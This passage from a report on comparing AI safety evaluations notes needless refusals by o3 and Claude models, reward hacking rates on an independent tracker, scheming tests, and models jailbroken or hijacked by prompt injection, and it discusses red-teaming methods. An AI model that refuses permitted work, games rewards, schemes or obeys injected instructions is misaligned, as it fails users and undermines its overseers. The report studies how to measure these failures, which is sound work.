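Epoch AI used two rules for counting those errors. In its comparison of hosts, it retried each failed request up to three times and then counted it as a wrong answer. For the scores on its public benchmarking hub, it makes sure no errors remain before publishing, except in extreme cases. Both rules are reasonable, because a host's errors matter to a customer choosing a host but not to a reader comparing models. However, the same model would have different GPQA-Diamond scores under the two rules, even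 though both scores came from one organisation.

Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold good enough for comparing models, but thinks leading products such as Claude Code are needed to measure the most a model can do. The International Network makes a similar distinction between fixed and tailored prompts. A developer that publishes only the tailored score shows what its model can do, but not that it is better than a rival in a standard scaffold.

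### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In mid-2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on both companies' public models and published the results on the same day. Using the same tests on both sets of models comes close to a common protocol, but OpenAI (2025) wrote that it was not aiming for "exact, apples-to-apples comparisons", since each company had better access to its own models and more knowledge of them. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) gives similar reasons for concentrating on broad impressions.

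Results were hard to compare partly because of where the test items came from. OpenAI tested whether users could talk a model out of its operator's instructions, using messages that human testers had found by attacking particular models. It replayed these messages word for word against the other models. OpenAI describes the set as aimed at its own models, and Claude models did very well on it, as one would expect of models that the attackers had never studied. In the terms of Chouldechova and colleagues, OpenAI's models faced direct attacks and Anthropic's faced transferred ones, so the conditions *C* differed although every model received the same messages. Similarly, OpenAI's partners had developed almost all the items in its scheming tests against OpenAI's smaller reasoning models.

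Grader errors also distorted the comparison between models. OpenAI tried about 20 variations of each of 60 forbidden questions and had an automatic grader score how bad each answer was. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored slightly worse than o3 and o4-mini. After reading many of the transcripts, OpenAI attributed most of that gap to the grader, which often marked tactful redirections as failures, and did so more often with Claude. In one case, a landlord asked how to turn away families and disabled people without saying so. Opus 4 replied with lawful ways to screen tenants, and the grader counted that as a successful jailbreak.

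OpenAI's main metric also magnified such mistakes. "Goodness@0.1" averages 1 minus the badness score over the worst tenth of attempts, here about 120 of 1,200. Suppose a model gave no harmful answers, but the grader wrongly assigned the maximum badness to 3% of them. Those 36 mistakes could all fall in the worst tenth and lower the score from a perfect 1.00 to 0.70.

The two reports also give opposite impressions of which company's models refuse too much. In OpenAI's hallucination tests, Claude models had refusal rates of up to 70%. In Anthropic's tests, o3 refused needlessly most often, in about 4% of conversations, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. These results are compatible because the companies counted different events, a difference that a single "refusal rate" column in a table would hide. OpenAI counted refusals to answer factual questions when the model couldn't look up the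 answer, while Anthropic counted refusals to do fairly harmless tasks in extreme invented scenarios.

Even results labeled "Claude Opus 4" came from different settings in the two reports. OpenAI usually tested the model with reasoning on, while Anthropic tested its own models with extended thinking off. In one of OpenAI's jailbreaking tests, Claude models unexpectedly did better without reasoning.

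OpenAI's models accept a "developer message", a separate set of instructions that ranks above the user's. Claude models had no equivalent, so OpenAI left the message out of its main comparison to treat all the models alike. In a test of whether a maths tutor could be talked into giving away the answer, adding the message raised o3's score above 0.98 and GPT‑4.1's above 0.75. Leaving it out makes the comparison fairer to the models, but a school choosing a tutoring service would use the message if it could, so it would learn more from a comparison that included it.

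Bowman and colleagues call the absolute values of their scores meaningless because the scores depend heavily on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting prompts. They add that clear differences between models generally reflect differences that a reader of the transcripts would notice. That seems right for large gaps within one company's report, but it doesn't justify comparing a score from one report with a score from the other.

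### Three prompt-injection rates between 2% and 3%

Recent figures for prompt injection look easy to compare. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Opus 5 gave an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports a figure OpenAI published in October, which implies a failure rate of 2.87%. In December, Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which applies 17 benchmarks to many developers' models. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks.

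The next table lists what the quoted figures show. "Unclear" means that the quoted figure doesn't give enough information to tell, though the organisation's own documentation may.

| | Opus 5, tested by Anthropic | GPT‑6 Sol, tested by OpenAI | Gemini 4 Argon, tested by Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published figure | 2.0% | 97.13% robust | 2.3% |
| Failure event | At least one injection succeeds | An indirect injection succeeds | The model is compromised |
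| Denominator | Series of attempts | Unclear | Unclear |
| Attempts | 15 | Unclear | 15 |
| Grader | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Unscorable results | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Interval | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

GPT‑6 Sol's 2.87% cannot be ranked against other models' rates without the number of attempts it covers. If 2.87% is the share of single attempts that succeed, the rate within 15 independent attempts could be anywhere from 2.87% to about 35%. If the figure already covers 15 attempts, the rate for a single attempt could be as low as 0.19%, about the same as Opus 5's. The figure also may not come from the same test as GPT‑5.6 Sol's 20.0% on the benchmark in Anthropic's card, so the two numbers don't show that OpenAI cut the failure rate by a factor of seven.

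Details get lost as a figure spreads. iAfrica reports that Gemini was compromised "within 15 attacks", but UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives the probability of compromise "across 15 different attacks", which could mean an average over the attacks. If so, the share of scenarios in which at least one attack works could be anything from 2.3% to 34.5%. It would be 34.5% if no scenario falls to more than one attack. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports the 2.3% as an attack success rate without mentioning the 15 attacks.

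Comparisons within the tracker are more reliable, because one organisation tested all the models. Gray Swan found a rate of 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, and no plausible change to the denominator or the interval would bring that close to Gemini's. Small gaps need more caution. On the tracker's reward hacking test, which used 25 scenarios, GPT‑6.2 Astra had a rate of 0.8% and Opus 5.5 had 4.1%. One scenario in 25 is 4%, so the 0.8% must come from repeated runs or partial scores, and a single scenario could account for almost all of the difference between the two models. It could not account for the much higher rate of Gemini 3.8 Flash, which was 62.8%.

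### A minimum record

The guidance and the failed comparisons suggest a short list of facts to publish with any rate. The last column of the table applies this list to the 4% rate of needless refusals that Bowman and colleagues report for o3.

| Field | What to record | o3's needless refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Estimand | The quantity and the population it describes | How often o3 refuses needlessly in extreme invented scenarios, not in ordinary use |
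| System | Version, host, scaffold, reasoning effort, safeguards | o3 through OpenAI's public interface, with some outside filters relaxed; reasoning effort not stated |
| Items | Number, origin, and any model they target | Scenarios that a Claude-based agent developed from 250 starting prompts |
| Failure event | The written criterion | A refusal that the grader scores highly because helping carries little real risk; cut-off not stated |
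| Denominator | Responses, items, sessions or goals, and how trials combine | Conversations |
| Trials and budget | Attempts per item, length, cost limits | About 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns; unclear whether for each model or for all six |
| Grader | Who or what, with its TPR and FPR on this model | Claude Opus 4, usually without knowing which model it was grading; error rates not stated |
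| Unscorable results | How many of each kind, and the rule for counting them | Not stated |
| Uncertainty | The interval, and which results count as independent | Not stated in the text |

Even this incomplete record allows a rough comparison of o3 and Sonnet 4. If each model had 1,250 independent conversations, the 95% interval around o3's 4% would run from 2.9% to 5.1%. If conversations that began from the same starting prompt tend to end alike, 250 is a safer sample size, and the interval widens to 1.6% to 6.4%. If the 1,250 conversations cover all six models, o3 had only about 208, and the interval runs from 1.3% to 6.7%. Sonnet 4's rate, below 1%, is under all three intervals, so o3 probably did refuse more often in these scenarios. Some doubt remains because a Claude model judged whether a rival's refusals were reasonable, and readers can't tell from the published result whether it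 judged Claude's own refusals by the same standard.

The record also prevents a mistaken comparison with the 70% in OpenAI's report, because the entries for the items and the failure event differ. Two rates can be compared when their records match in every field except the one the claim is about, which for most claims is the system.

If a record omits the underlying results, readers still depend on the evaluator's choices. With the number of trials, failures and unscorable results for each item, readers could recalculate the rate as an average or as pass@*k*, treat unscorable trials however they choose, and put an interval around the rate. The International Network already recommends that evaluators keep full logs of the model's work and the grader's, along with the model version, host, code version and settings, but it doesn't ask them to publish the results for each item.

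Evaluators who use different counting rules can still produce comparable failure rates if they report item-level results and use similar items, settings and graders. Without item-level results, a common protocol is the only reliable way to rank models. Readers shouldn't rank models by a figure that has neither, though it can still count as evidence about the model tested.

### Gaming, dangerous items and cost

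Once developers know the items in a fixed test, they can train on them, deliberately or by accident, and every later comparison will favour whoever did so most. The International Network suggests keeping questions or answers private. NIST is trying this in AITE, a voluntary programme that tests models on blind data. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme will grow in four phases, starting with a limited number of models and tasks, and that NIST has warned against reading too much into the early results.

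Keeping test items private prevents outsiders from checking them for faults. If Chu and colleagues had kept their 160 requests private, outsiders couldn't have noticed that some of the "harmful" ones were harmless. A reasonable compromise is to publish results under anonymous item numbers and let an independent reviewer inspect a random sample of the items.

A developer can also learn to block a fixed list of attacks without making its model more resistant to new ones. In CAISI's hijacking study, a new attack did far better than the strongest existing one, which suggests that tests using only known attacks could greatly understate failure rates. For safeguards, it is better to standardise the attacker's budget, information and goals, and to let the attack change with the model. Results would then depend partly on the attackers' skill, so the same team should attack every model.

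Publishing test items can also be dangerous. OpenAI could print the most effective prompt from its maths-tutor test in full because the worst outcome was a solved maths problem, but nobody should publish a prompt that reliably elicits a recipe for a nerve agent. This is a good reason to withhold prompts and answers, but a poor reason to withhold the rest of the record. The denominator, the number of attempts, the grader's error rates and the count of unscorable results would be of almost no use to an attacker. For the most hazardous subjects, a government institute could hold the items and confirm that two developers used comparable ones.

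Cost is a harder objection to answer. eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI* quotes Anthropic's expectation that closely coordinated exercises will remain a small part of its safety testing. Independent evaluators have less money, and the International Network leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice. Most of the minimum record costs little, because an evaluator who has run a test already knows its settings, its denominator and how many trials crashed. Measuring the grader's errors is expensive, because 200 human labels for each combination of ten models and five attack methods adds up to 10,000 labels. It makes sense to start with pairs of models whose order could change if the grader is wrong, and to skip pairs as far apart as 2.3% and 94.3%.

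Some organisations don't need results that are comparable across the whole industry. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from August, describes how organisations can build assessments around their own aims. A hospital that tests three models on its own discharge letters gets a useful comparison if it tests all three the same way. Its figures would be of little use to a bank, which would have to run its own test or rely on a common one.
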